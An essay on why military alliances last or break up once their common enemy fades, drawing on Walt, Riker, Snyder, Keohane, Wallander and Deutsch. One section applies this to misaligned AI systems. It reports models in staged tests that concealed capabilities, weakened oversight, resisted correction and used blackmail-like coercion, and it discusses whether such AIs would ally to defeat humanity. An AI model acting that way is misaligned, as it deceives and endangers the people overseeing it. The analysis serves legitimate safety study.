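# Why alliances endure or dissolve once their common threat recedes

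## What happens to an alliance when its enemy is gone

States that share an enemy often join forces against it even when they distrust one another. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union fought Nazi Germany together from 1941. Within a few years of Germany's surrender, Britain and the United States were still allies, but the Soviet Union was their opponent in the Cold War. Political scientists and historians have long asked why only some partnerships outlive their enemy. More recently, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have asked a similar question about AI systems that might join forces against people.

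### Alliances, coalitions, threats and spoils

An alliance is a formal written agreement between independent states to cooperate militarily. Arnold Wolfers (1968), in the encyclopedia entry *Alliances*, treated a promise of mutual military assistance as central, and added that a state could help without sending troops, for example by letting another state station forces on its soil or move them across it. Other scholars use the word more loosely, but Duffield (2012), in the survey *Alliances*, objects that the loosest definitions include pacts whose signatories promise only not to attack each other. Parties to such a pact are guarding against one another rather than pooling their strength against an outsider, so they have no common enemy to lose.

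A coalition is a set of parties that fight or act together against an opponent, with or without a treaty. Wolford's *The Politics of Military Coalitions* contrasts states that sign treaties for collective defence, such as the members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), with states that fight a war side by side, such as the powers that fought Napoleonic France. The two groups overlap only in part. NATO's members never fought the Soviet Union, the state they had allied against, and many states have fought together without a treaty.

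By most accounts, either kind of group is held together by a common threat, an outside actor whose power and apparent intentions endanger every member. A threat depends on more than power. During much of the Cold War, the American-led alliances were stronger than the Soviet-led ones, yet France, West Germany, Japan and Britain sided with the United States because the Soviet Union was closer, kept massive ground forces and professed a hostile ideology.

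Spoils are the territory, resources or power that victory makes available for division. Austria and Prussia took the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein from Denmark in 1864 and split them in August 1865, with Prussia getting Schleswig and Austria getting Holstein. Spoils can also be a rise in rank, because when a great power falls, the survivors move up, some further than others.

### How a threat recedes

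When an enemy loses a war, the victors have spoils to divide, and the balance of strength among them may have shifted during the fighting. But defeat does not always remove the danger. After 1918, Britain and France both still regarded Germany as the main threat to European stability, although it was weak for the moment.

An enemy may also collapse by itself, as the Soviet Union did in 1991. NATO had not fought it, so its members had no conquered territory to quarrel over, but the distribution of power had changed as sharply as after a great war. Russia kept the largest share of the Soviet arsenal, and Duffield notes that no other country on the continent yet surpassed it in military strength.

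Finally, a threat can recede without any change in power, because the adversary's intentions change or seem to. A government may cut the forces it would need for an attack, or give up the aims that alarmed its neighbours. France after Napoleon is close to a pure example. The victors left it largely intact under a restored monarchy, and in 1818 they admitted it to their own alliance. For the allies, this is the least secure of the three changes, since a new leader can revive old aims while the state still has the means to pursue them.

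Real cases mix the three. Soviet aims, for example, softened under Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, before the Soviet state dissolved. The three are still worth distinguishing because each leaves the allies with different things to fight over and fear.

### Four outcomes

Sometimes the partnership lapses, and its members stop acting together without fighting each other. Britain and France came near to this after 1918. They argued for years over how much Germany should pay in reparations, and Britain stood aside when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in January 1923, but neither country looked for allies against the other.

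Former allies may go to war with each other. Austria and Prussia did so in 1866, two years after their joint victory over Denmark.

The strongest member may end up ruling the rest. Athens turned the Delian League, which Greek cities had formed against Persia, into its own empire. Wolfers similarly described the smaller members of the communist alliances of his day as "allies in name but satellites in fact".

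The members may also stay together and find a new purpose. The four powers that beat Napoleon renewed their alliance in November 1815, partly to guard against a French revival and partly to manage European affairs together. In rare cases the allies become one state. Wolfers cites Germany and Switzerland as cases where wartime alliances came before unification.

A single coalition can produce more than one of these outcomes. After the Allied victory in 1945, the Soviet Union became the adversary of Britain and the United States, while those two drew closer. The apparent outcome also depends on when it is assessed. Austria joined Britain and France against Russia in December 1854, and in April 1856, with the war won, the three signed a treaty to uphold the peace settlement. The alliance seemed to have survived its victory, but in 1859 France and Austria were at war in Italy.

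### The claim that victors fall out

Scholars of international politics long treated break-up as the normal case. Wolfers wrote that alliances usually "break up when the original common danger lessens or disappears". The political scientist William Riker looked at diplomacy after the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, and concluded in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that "the winning coalitions of total war do not long survive victory". Stephen Walt, whose 1987 book *The Origins of Alliances* shaped much later work, called the disintegration of victorious coalitions a recurring pattern and listed four instances: Austria and Prussia after 1864, Britain and France after the First World War, the Soviet Union and the United States after the Second, and China and Vietnam after the American withdrawal from Vietnam.

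The claim that alliances fall apart after victory rests on little evidence. Riker based it on three wars, while Wolfers said only that it "usually" happens and gave no count. In *Victims of Success?*, written on a NATO research fellowship, James Davis examined five victorious great-power coalitions between 1814 and 1945 and concluded that falling out is rare. The coalition against Napoleon became the core of the Concert of Europe, a system of consultation among the great powers that lasted in some form until the Crimean War four decades later. Britain and France did not break with each other after 1918. Only the break between the Soviet Union and the Western allies came close to what Davis expected from the standard theory, and he attributed it more to the clash over how to govern Eastern Europe than to power alone.

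Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a falling-out. Davis counts only cases where former allies balance against each other, by arming or seeking partners, or where they cannot agree on the spoils because each fears the other will gain more. The Austro-Prussian war of 1866 does not meet that test, because the two had already divided the duchies and, in his reading, fought over who would unite Germany and on what terms. He may well be right about the motive, but someone who wants to know whether former allies are likely to fight each other will count the war whatever its motive.

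His sample also excludes small and medium powers, as he acknowledges, so it omits the Balkan League, whose members beat the Ottoman Empire in 1912–1913 and were at war with one another within weeks of the peace. Phillips and Wolford (2021), in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, use a wider sample and report a less reassuring result. In 12 of 26 war-winning coalitions since 1815, at least two members later went to war with each other. That is nearly half, but a coalition is counted even if only one pair of members fought, and large coalitions contain many pairs (ten members make 45). The other 14 coalitions did not necessarily hold together, since the figure does not capture those that lapsed quietly.

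Some alliances have long outlasted their enemy, and NATO is the best-known. Duffield records that between 1990 and 2012 it took in 12 new members and ran combat operations in Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Libya, although Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of the balance of power, had called it "a disappearing thing" after the Cold War. In *Alliances*, a later encyclopedia entry, Timothy Crawford repeats the traditional rule that wartime alliances tend to unravel after victory, but names NATO as one that went on working long after its main opponent had crumbled. Predicting whether an alliance will last therefore requires knowing something about its members, or about what they have built together, as well as whether its enemy is gone.

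### Misaligned AI and the argument from foresight

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) uses the term somewhat more broadly, for a tendency to act against the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Its example is an early version of a widely used chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail and exposure. No one intended that output, but producing an unpleasant message is very different from pursuing a plan.

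The argument about AI coalitions depends on the stronger case, in which a system has lasting goals that people stand in the way of. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, writes that studies have not demonstrated such goals in deployed frontier models, the most capable systems in use. In staged tests, however, models have concealed their capabilities, weakened oversight, resisted correction and used coercion to reach their goals. Problems have also occurred outside staged tests. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems act with substantial autonomy and pursue objectives that their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. It cites two cases from July 2026, one that the UK AI Security Institute reported and one that involved OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an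 evaluation. Loss of control under this definition does not require a lasting goal hostile to people, so these incidents do not settle whether any system has one.

If several powerful AI systems with roughly equal abilities arrive, would their differences protect people? *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* includes, among questions that readers commonly raise, whether AI systems with different goals might balance each other out so that none could defeat humanity. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual work), describes a related hope. Systems that do not share human goals probably do not share each other's either, so their makers might play them off against one another, for instance by having one supervise another. The essay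 rejects this hope on the ground that powerful systems could bargain with each other far more easily than with people.

A reader replied to the essay that Germany and Japan formed a "coalition of necessity" in the Second World War and would almost certainly have come into conflict if they had won, as the West and the Soviet Union did.

The argument from foresight goes a step beyond that comparison. It holds that the quarrel after victory would prevent the alliance before it. Set out in full, it has five premises:

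1. Several misaligned AI systems exist, and their goals differ from one another's as well as from people's.
2. Humanity is an obstacle to all of them, and its defeat would remove the obstacle they have in common.
3. With that obstacle gone, they would fight over what victory had made available.
4. Each system can foresee that fight before any joint attack begins.
5. Each expects the fight to cost it more than it stands to gain from a joint victory, compared with what it could get by staying out.

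The conclusion is that each system declines to ally against humanity in the first place. This depends on the fifth premise, which is easy to overlook, because a system could be certain that a fight would follow and still prefer its chances in that fight to its position under human control.

### Evidence from theory, experiment and history

Scholars have proposed many reasons why allies might part or stay together, but they developed many of these theories with the famous cases already in view. Duffield argues that some explanations of why alliances persist grew out of NATO's survival, so it is no surprise that they fit that case, and he doubts that they will apply to many others. Several rival theories fit NATO equally well, so its survival does little to help choose between them.

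Formal models make assumptions explicit by specifying what each party wants and can do, then deriving its best choice. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (Niou and Zeigler) models enemies who ally against a common threat. Contrary to what one might expect, rivalry inside the alliance in this model leads the partners to commit more to the fight, and they become more likely to win. *Alliance Dynamics in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (Krainin and Schub, 2021) models three countries that consider future changes in military strength when choosing allies. Such models establish what follows from their assumptions, but not whether any government, let alone any AI system, meets them.

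Experiments let a researcher vary one condition at a time and watch what people or AI agents do. But they lack realism, because participants play for small sums or points and nobody's survival is at stake.

Statistics cover many real alliances, but the counts depend on definitions, as the gap between Davis's "rare" and the figure of 12 in 26 shows. Causes are harder to establish. Defensive alliances from 1815 to 2003 lasted 13.4 years on average in the data Duffield uses, so an alliance that ends a decade after its victory may have ended at about the usual age, for reasons unrelated to the loss of its enemy. Historical case studies can get closer to motives through letters, treaties and the order of events. But scholars can easily pick cases that suit a thesis, and even careful ones can read the same case in opposite ways, as Walt and Davis did with Britain and France after 1918.

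The historical evidence is also all about people and the states they run. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes a scenario in which AI systems settle their differences by building a single successor, giving it a weighted mix of their goals and handing it all their resources. The unifications Wolfers mentions are the nearest human counterpart, but the citizens of the new states were still free to disagree.

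## Theories that tie alliances to threat, and the fear of abandonment and entrapment

Most theories of why alliances end began as theories of why they form. In *Alliances*, Duffield explains that membership reduces a state's freedom and makes it depend on others, so a state accepts it only while the original reasons for joining hold. If a common threat brought the members together, their alliance should weaken when that threat disappears. Their next steps depend on what made the enemy threatening.

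### Balance of power and balance of threat

Kenneth Waltz gave the simplest answer in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). In his balance-of-power theory, weaker states combine against a state much stronger than the rest because it endangers them whatever it intends. He wrote that secondary states with a free choice "flock to the weaker side; for it is the stronger side that threatens them".

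Suppose an enemy has 10 units of military strength and two allies have 6 and 5. Together the allies have 11, enough to hold the enemy off. If the enemy drops to 4, the ally with 6 becomes the strongest of the three. By Waltz's logic, the alliance should then lapse, and the ally with 5 should start to worry about its partner. It might even turn to the former enemy, since their combined 9 would exceed the partner's 6.

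Walt revised this into balance-of-threat theory, in which the danger a state poses depends on its power, proximity, capacity to attack and perceived intentions (*Testing theories of alliance formation*, 1988). The ally with 5 may have little to fear from a stronger partner that lies across an ocean and has never claimed its land. The alliance might fade without hostility between the partners. It might also end while the enemy still has all 10 units, if the enemy's intentions seem to soften.

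Walt pointed to coalitions far larger than a balance of power would require. Britain, France and Russia began the First World War with 27.9% of world industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After Russia had left and the United States had joined, the coalition's share was 51.7%. The Cold War alliances were also lopsided. In 1950 the United States accounted for about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union for 13.5%. Fear of German and Soviet aims can explain these coalitions in a way that power alone cannot.

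Eyre Crowe, a British official, distinguished a country's strength from its intentions in a 1907 memorandum. He welcomed a powerful Germany and promised it British goodwill as long as it kept to the legitimate defence of its interests. But he warned that harm to Britain or its allies would bring hostility.

Walt's 1988 study compared the two theories on the alliance policies of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, and found that threat explained them better. But the study examined how states choose partners, so it offers only indirect evidence about when they leave them. Duffield also objects that it is often unclear beforehand which state a government will see as aggressive. If scholars infer that allies felt threatened only from the fact that they stayed together, they can't use that threat to explain why the alliance lasted.

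### What ends an alliance and what preserves it

In *Why alliances endure or collapse*, Walt (1997) treated a change in the threat as the most important reason alliances end. The enemy may change, or a member may grow strong enough to need no help and to alarm its partners. Members may also find other protection, for instance if their own forces outgrow the enemy's or new weapons make attack harder.

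Walt considered alliances formed to attack especially fragile, because victory removes their purpose and starts a dispute over the gains. The alliance between Prussia and Italy in 1866 lasted only a few weeks. In the data Duffield uses, purely defensive alliances lasted 15.1 years on average, and those with an offensive element lasted 8.2 years.

Doubts about an ally's credibility can break up an alliance even if the enemy is as dangerous as ever. Sometimes the allies lack the means to win. French victories in 1794–95 convinced Spain and Prussia that they could not keep fighting, and the coalition against revolutionary France fell apart. Allies may also doubt each other's will to fight, particularly if they are distant or very unequal, since a danger to one may hardly affect the other. The Soviet collapse raised such doubts in Europe and Asia because it removed the clearest reason for the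 United States to defend its allies there.

Domestic politics can end an alliance. Leaders who take power in a revolution have little sympathy for governments that supported the old regime, and after the revolutions in Cuba in 1959 and Iran in 1979, the new rulers soon broke with the United States. Ideological differences that allies set aside to face a common danger can return. A shared doctrine can also divide allies if it requires a single leader, as communism did, because they then compete to lead.

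Other leaders attack an alliance to win support at home. Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's integrated command, New Zealand closed its ports to American warships unless the United States confirmed that they carried no nuclear weapons, and the Philippines made American forces leave Subic Bay in 1992. Walt observed that all three countries still benefited from American protection, so they gave up little. By the same logic, every member loses less by leaving when the threat recedes, and a domestic quarrel that the alliance once survived may then be enough to end it.

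A dominant member can hold an alliance together by paying most of its costs, rewarding loyal partners and punishing those who try to leave. The Soviet Union used force to keep Hungary in the Warsaw Pact in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. This works only while the leader thinks its allies are worth the expense, and it may stop thinking so once the enemy collapses.

Governments also keep commitments they no longer value because they fear that dropping one ally will make the others nervous. Walt attributed the American reluctance to withdraw troops from South Korea partly to this fear. Lobbies with a stake in an alliance can delay its end, though he doubted that they could prevent it for long. He also thought that joint institutions and a sense of shared identity help alliances last.

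The list includes so many reasons for alliances to endure or dissolve that it can explain almost any outcome after the fact. It is more useful for distinguishing causes triggered by an enemy's fall from those, such as revolution, that can occur at any time.

### Riker's size principle

Riker gave a different explanation for the break-up of victorious coalitions in *The Theory of Political Coalitions*. He assumed that winners can gain only what losers lose, that they can divide the winnings as they like, and that everyone knows how strong everyone else is. Under those conditions, his size principle holds that a coalition should be just large enough to win, because each extra member takes a share of the prize and leaves one fewer loser to take it from.

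In a hypothetical system of five equal states, any three can beat the other two and take 12 units from each. Three winners share 24 units and get 8 each. Four winners have only one loser to take from and get 3 each, and a coalition of all five gets nothing.

Total war can leave the victors in the same position as those five. Suppose three allies have won and taken everything the losers had. The three have nobody left to take from together, but any two of them could turn on the third, take 12 units and keep 6 each.

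They will not necessarily attack. If the attack uses up 7 units for each of them, they end up worse off. They also end up worse off if war would destroy more than 6 units that each gains from peace and trade among the three. In that case, the assumption that one side's gain is another's loss no longer holds.

It is also uncertain which two states would combine, because the intended victim can offer one of the plotters 7 units to change sides. No pair is secure, and any member might end up as the target. If a plot succeeds, the weaker of the two remaining states faces a stronger partner that has no other state to take from. A state that foresees this may refuse to join the plot.

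Governments seldom know exactly how much strength they need, so they may keep extra allies as insurance. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1, far beyond a bare winning margin. Phillips and Wolford found a mixed record among victorious coalitions, which is consistent with this. Riker identified a real motive for allies to split, but it leads to a split only if it outweighs the losses from fighting, the benefits of peace and the fear of being the next target.

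### The alliance security dilemma

Allies who still need each other must decide how firmly to commit. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described this choice as a dilemma between the fear that an ally will fail to give support when it is needed (abandonment) and the fear that an ally will draw one into a conflict over interests one does not share (entrapment).

If a government promises full support, its ally has less reason to look for other partners, and the risk of abandonment falls. But the ally, now sure of help, can take a harder line in its own disputes, which raises the risk of entrapment. The government also weakens its bargaining position, because it can no longer threaten to stay out.

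A vaguer promise of support forces an ally to be more careful, but the ally may also begin to doubt the promise and come to terms with another state, perhaps the enemy.

A state's support for its ally also affects the enemy. Firm support may deter an attack or provoke one, and the ambiguity that restrains the ally may embolden the opponent. Before 1914 the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, realised that Britain's tightening ties with France and Russia were alarming Germany, but he feared losing both partners if he loosened those ties. His clear warning to Germany that Britain would not stay neutral came too late to affect German decisions, and historians still disagree about whether an earlier warning could have prevented the war.

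Whether a state fears abandonment or entrapment more depends partly on two kinds of dependence. A state is directly dependent if it needs its ally's forces to defend itself. It is indirectly dependent if it could defend itself alone but must keep the enemy from gaining control of its ally. Snyder argued that the stronger partner is usually less directly dependent and more indirectly dependent than the weaker one.

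Snyder's evidence came from alliances that still had an opponent. The 1984 article dealt with the European powers in 1904–1914 and with NATO at the time of writing, and *Alliance politics* later examined 22 episodes of bargaining between allies from 1879 to 1914. Applying the dilemma to an alliance that has lost its enemy therefore extends it beyond the cases he studied.

### Two allies before and after

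In this example, A is the stronger ally, B is the weaker one, and E is their common enemy. B also has a border dispute with a small neighbour, and A has no interest in that border. The numbers below are invented to show the logic and apply if the dispute becomes a war that B cannot win alone.

| | E is strong | E is weak |
|---|---|---|
| A's loss if B is defeated | 50 | 10 |
| A's cost of fighting for B | 20 | 20 |
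| Chance, in B's view, that A stays out | 10% | 60% |
| B's loss if it fights alone | 100 | 40 |
| B's expected loss from abandonment | 10 | 24 |

While E is strong, B's defeat would open the way for E, so A would rather spend 20 on helping B than lose 50. Once E is weak, A would lose only 10 if B were defeated, so it would rather accept that loss than spend 20. B now has less to lose because E can no longer overrun it, but it is also much less sure of A's help, so its expected loss rises from 10 to 24. If B had no border dispute, its loss from standing alone might be only 5 and its expected loss 3, and the alliance could lapse without alarming anyone. The weaker ally's fear of abandonment therefore grows only if it faces another danger.

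A fears abandonment less because it needs B less, but the treaty can now entrap it. Suppose that breaking the treaty would damage A's reputation with other allies, a loss of 15. While E is strong, this makes no difference because A would fight anyway. Once E is weak, A would lose 25 by staying out (10 from B's defeat and 15 from the broken promise) but 20 by fighting, so it fights over a border it does not care about. Without the treaty, it would have stayed out and lost 10.

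A therefore has reason to loosen the treaty. B will see this as the start of abandonment and may arm or look for another protector, which gives A even less reason to stay. The alliance can end this way even if there are no spoils to quarrel over.

Weaker allies can also fear entrapment. In *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, Peh, Park and Paik (2026) studied South Korea during three nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea, in 1993–94, 2002–05 and 2017–18. Seoul depended on American protection, but a war that Washington started could have been fought on the Korean Peninsula. In their account, Seoul responded by consulting Washington, seeking outside support for a settlement and offering North Korea inducements to negotiate.

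An ally freed from its main enemy may also want help in wars elsewhere. Onea (2024), in *How to entrap your protector*, calls it reverse entrapment when the stronger partner draws in the weaker, and gives NATO's intervention in Kosovo as an example.

### Is entrapment rare?

Tongfi Kim argued in 2011 that alliances seldom entrap their members. Onea summarises the arguments of Kim and other sceptics. Clear examples are hard to find, and historians dispute even the standard one, Austria-Hungary's supposed entrapment of Germany in 1914. Strong states can write treaties that cover only certain attacks. For example, Russia declined to help Armenia in 2020, saying that the fighting was in Nagorno-Karabakh, outside the territory their treaty protected. A weak ally also needs the alliance more than its protector does, so its threats to leave are mostly bluff.

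American experience since 1945 supports the sceptics of entrapment. The speaker at the Belfer Center's *Entangling Alliances?* seminar reported hardly any evidence, across all US military conflicts in that period, that alliances had drawn the country into fighting it might otherwise have avoided.

Onea replies that the sceptics have looked mainly at formal treaties. An informal partnership has no written limits on support, so a weak state can draw its protector in by small steps. He argues that the Ottoman Empire manoeuvred Britain into the Crimean War in this way. Britain intervened in January 1854 but signed an alliance with the Ottomans only in March. Britain also depended indirectly on the Ottomans, because their defeat would have strengthened Russia.

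One case shows that entrapment can happen but is little evidence of how often it does. The sceptics' count is also limited evidence, because governments that fear entrapment take precautions, and when these succeed there is no war to count. If Onea is right that the weaker partner's influence over its protector comes from indirect dependence, that influence should decline once the enemy is weak. The protector may then complain more about its commitments even though they are less likely to draw it into an unwanted war. The risk may not fall, however, if it has staked its reputation on those commitments.

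### What would count against each theory

If states stayed allied to the strongest country for decades after that country's rival collapsed, without arming against their ally or looking for other partners, that would be strong evidence against balance-of-power theory. NATO since 1991 is the obvious test. Defenders can always answer that balancing takes time, so they need to say in advance how long it should take.

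Testing balance-of-threat theory requires evidence of perceived threat that is independent of the alliance's survival, such as war plans, intelligence estimates and troop deployments. If these showed that the members no longer expected an attack from anyone, yet the alliance stayed as strong as before, something other than threat would be holding it together. A collapse while every member still rated the danger as high as ever would also count against the theory, but not against Walt's longer list of causes, which includes doubts about allies' promises and domestic upheaval. Researchers have to test that list one mechanism at a time, for example by checking whether leaders attack alliances more often when their countries would lose little by leaving.

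The size principle would be weakened if victors knew they could expel a member with little loss and gain from doing so, but stayed together or admitted more states instead. The admission of France to the victors' alliance in 1818 looks like such a case, but another war against a great power would have brought substantial losses.

Snyder's dilemma would not hold if firmer promises generally made allies more cautious, or if looser ones left them no more inclined to seek other partners. Escape clauses in treaties offer a sharper test. If governments can use them to reduce the risk of entrapment without making their allies more afraid of abandonment, there is no dilemma.

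## Theories of persistence: institutions, sunk costs and shared identity

Theories based on threat are better at explaining why states form alliances than why some alliances continue without an enemy. McCalla (1996), in *NATO's persistence after the cold war*, found this weakness in balance-of-power theories. Other scholars start from what allies acquire while working together, which may include joint organisations, mutual trust and a sense of shared community.

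### Why keeping costs less than building

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) asked whether economic cooperation could outlast the American dominance that had helped to create it. The United States had led the creation of the main institutions for money and trade after 1945, when it dominated the world economy, but by the 1970s its lead had shrunk. An alliance that has lost its enemy is in a similar position, because the condition that produced it has gone.

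Governments may fail to reach an agreement even when all of them would gain from it, because they have to find out what the others want, negotiate terms and guess whether the others will keep their word. Once an institution exists, much of this work is already done. Officials meet regularly, know how to reach a decision and sometimes see one another's confidential papers. Keohane concluded that an institution can survive in conditions under which no one could have founded it. He had already argued in *The demand for international regimes* (1982) that institutions that supply good information create demand for their own continuation.

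He supported the point with Oliver Williamson's model of firms that collude on prices. In that model, conditions must be very good before rival firms start to cooperate, but the firms keep cooperating until conditions are much worse. Suppose, on an invented scale, that cooperation begins only when conditions reach 8 and ends only when they fall below 3. At 5, firms that already cooperate will continue, but others will not start. By the same reasoning, two groups of states could face the same weak threat today and behave differently because only one of them faced a strong threat in the past.

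The National Interest's *Is There Life After Victory?* notes that victors may begin to worry about one another. This makes information especially valuable to them. If they discuss budgets and plan operations together in a shared organisation, they have less to guess about.

A government that leaves one institution may also face retaliation in another, or find that other states trust its promises less. Keohane doubted that retaliation would restrain governments much, because it also hurts the state that carries it out. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on world trade at the time, allowed retaliation, but members had used the provision only once and to little effect. He thought reputation was a stronger restraint, because the damage falls on the state that breaks the rules. Even so, if an institution had no links to others, he expected governments to abandon it once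 they had a better alternative.

### Sunk costs and replacement costs

A sunk cost is an expense that no later decision can recover, so it should not sway a rational member of an alliance. Past investment alone is therefore a bad reason to stay, although people often cite it to explain why alliances last. Keohane quotes the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who accepted this point but added that past spending may have left behind something useful. Members should then consider what it will yield from now on and what they would have to spend to replace it.

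In this example, a group of allies must spend 60 to set up a joint headquarters, agree on procedures and train their forces to work together. Running the organisation then costs 8 a year. The members look ten years ahead. The figures are invented, cover the whole group and ignore interest.

| | Threat present | Threat gone, other work available | Threat gone, little other work |
|---|---|---|---|
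| Yearly benefit | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Yearly upkeep | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Net benefit over ten years | 220 | 40 | −20 |
| Result of founding it now for 60 | +160 | −20 | −80 |
| Result of keeping it once it exists | +220 | +40 | −20 |

With the threat gone, the organisation may still provide benefits worth 12 a year, perhaps by patrolling a nearby sea or helping members monitor each other's forces. Nobody would pay 60 today for a return of 40, but the members have already paid, and closing the headquarters would not recover their money. They keep it because they would get 40 by doing so and nothing by closing it, and they should make the same choice whether they originally spent 60 or 600.

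If the organisation has little other work, it costs more than it yields. A member who wants to keep it because of the 60 already spent is making a mistake.

However, the cost of replacing an organisation can justify keeping it, even at a loss, if the threat might return. Suppose the members lose 2 a year by keeping it and will know in five years whether the threat has returned. Keeping it until then would cost 10, whereas closing it and having to rebuild it would cost 60. Keeping it is therefore worthwhile if the chance of the threat's return is above one in six. An even smaller chance might be enough, because the allies would be exposed while they rebuilt.

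Alliance members that give up an existing arrangement might fail to rebuild it. Wallander (2000) notes in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability* that they must then bargain over its replacement and may end up with something worse.

An alliance can benefit its members as a group while leaving one of them worse off. Suppose two allies share the yearly upkeep of 8 equally, but one receives 9 of the yearly benefit of 12 and the other only 3. The second loses 1 a year and has reason to leave, although the pair together gains 4. If the first paid 6 of the upkeep and the second paid 2, both would gain from staying. They may fail to agree on that split, particularly if each suspects the other of exaggerating its readiness to leave.

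### General and specific assets

The example assumed that the organisation could take up other work at no extra cost. Wallander thought that arguments about the cost of building institutions were incomplete because they did not show which institutions could take up other work. It is easy to say afterwards that members must have valued an institution because they kept it. The Warsaw Pact was also an established institution, but it dissolved.

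She borrowed from economics the distinction between specific assets, which are investments tied to one purpose, place or relationship, and general assets, which are useful for many. American naval bases in the western Pacific, for example, are fixed in place and were meant for use against the Soviet Union, while aircraft carriers can go wherever a new problem arises. A specific asset usually does its own job better but loses more of its value when the job changes.

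An alliance's institutional assets are its staffs, procedures, commands and rules. General assets include ways of sharing information and of making and carrying out joint decisions, which almost any organisation needs. Wallander divided specific assets by the problem they address. Some are for deterring or fighting an enemy, such as forces stationed along the route it would probably take. Others are for managing instability and mistrust, such as mediation, or multinational commands that make it harder for any member to act alone.

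She therefore predicted that an alliance with assets only for use against its enemy should disappear when the enemy does. An alliance that also has assets for managing instability and mistrust should be able to adapt, since allies can still distrust each other and wars can still break out nearby. General assets make adapting cheaper. In the numerical example, an alliance that spent 10 preparing for its new work would still have a net gain of 30 over ten years. If it had to spend 50 on new commands and different forces, it would lose 10, and its members should let it dissolve.

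Wallander also pointed to assets that bind members to each other. Some European members of NATO chose not to build large fleets of transport aircraft because they expected to rely on American ones. A country that has specialised in this way needs its partner even for operations unrelated to the old enemy, so it has more to lose by leaving the alliance.

Wallander accepted that American policy was essential to NATO's adaptation, but she noted that the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) also adapted in the 1990s without much help from the United States. This suggests that the strongest member does not simply decide which institutions survive.

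She said three findings would count against her theory: that NATO had survived by turning its specifically anti-Soviet assets to new uses, that it had been unable to use its general assets for new work, or that its new activities owed nothing to its earlier methods of managing mistrust. She judged that NATO's record after the Cold War fitted her theory, but acknowledged that a single case offers no variation in the outcome. NATO's survival alone therefore cannot show that alliances without such assets dissolve.

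The classification is also open to dispute. Wallander counted NATO's integrated military command as a general asset, although she wrote that the Soviet threat was the impetus for it. In 1989, someone could reasonably have called it a specific asset and predicted that it would be of little use without the Soviet Union. In a stronger test, researchers would classify the assets of several alliances while their enemies were still dangerous, then see which alliances lasted after the threat receded.

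Few alliances have had substantial institutions to adapt. Duffield reports in *Alliances* that of 263 defensive alliances formed between 1815 and 2003, only 41 had founding agreements that provided for a permanent bureaucracy, and 28 for an integrated military command. Most of these date from after the Second World War. The counts exclude institutions that allies built later, which can be extensive. NATO's treaty, for example, created little more than a council.

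A working organisation does not prove that its members would still fight for each other. Walt compared an ageing alliance to the picture of Dorian Gray, because ministers can keep meeting and issuing statements while their countries' interests drift apart. If nothing forces the members to act, he warned, "the alliance may be dead long before anyone notices". He also doubted that institutions could do much for states whose aims conflict.

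### Officials with a stake in survival

An alliance may also last because the people who work for it want it to, even if its members would be better off without it. In the last column of the table, the members lose 2 a year, but part of the 8 they spend on upkeep goes to staff salaries.

NATO also has supporters outside its headquarters. Walt described a network of former NATO officials, officers, journalists and policy analysts who had spent their careers on the alliance and enjoyed its conferences. Many no doubt sincerely believe it is valuable. They may also write the studies that governments use to judge it, which could inflate the benefits in a calculation like the one above.

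Duffield lists tactics that McCalla identified among organisations trying to survive. Officials can resist change, insist that their organisation is still necessary, or propose new missions that keep governments interested without endangering its main functions.

McCalla observed that NATO survives only as long as its members wish it to. Duffield found little evidence that its bureaucracy had much influence on their decisions. By contrast, a report from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that NATO's officials played a pivotal and overlooked part in its adaptation.

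Evidence about who proposed each new task and who contributed to it would help to settle this. If governments brought a problem to the alliance and supplied troops and money, they probably found its assets useful. If the alliance's own officials proposed the task and governments approved it but contributed almost nothing, the officials' interest in the organisation's survival is a better explanation. Some cases will be mixed, because officials who want to save the organisation have good reason to look for work that governments need done.

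### Deutsch's security communities

Institutions can make a partner's behaviour easier to predict, but a government may still keep plans for fighting that partner. In *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), the political scientist Karl Deutsch and seven colleagues studied how states stop making such plans. They called the result a security community, a group whose members confidently expect to settle their disputes without force for a long time to come.

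In an amalgamated security community, formerly independent units have merged under a common government, as in the United States. In a pluralistic one, the governments remain separate, as with the United States and Canada. A merger is not enough to create a security community, since the peoples of the Habsburg Empire shared a government but did not develop the necessary sense of belonging together.

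Norway and Sweden show that a pluralistic community can form after a merger fails. They shared a king from 1814, and both mobilised troops when Norway broke away in 1905. They settled that dispute peacefully and later stopped preparing to fight each other.

Deutsch's group studied historical cases from Europe and North America to find the conditions behind such outcomes, and identified three for a pluralistic community. Its members need compatible political values, at least on matters that affect their relations. They must be able to respond to each other's needs and messages quickly and without violence. And each must be able to predict roughly how the others will behave.

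An amalgamated community required more, including an expectation of economic gain, links between many parts of the societies and people who could move among them. Partly for this reason, the group concluded that pluralistic communities were easier to achieve and preserve. Walt's summary, which did not separate the two forms, emphasised compatible values, expected economic gains, dense trade and communication, and wide contacts among elites.

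In Deutsch's cases, outside threats more often encouraged temporary alliances than lasting unions, which relied mainly on other sources of support. If that is right, losing an enemy should do little harm to a community that has already formed.

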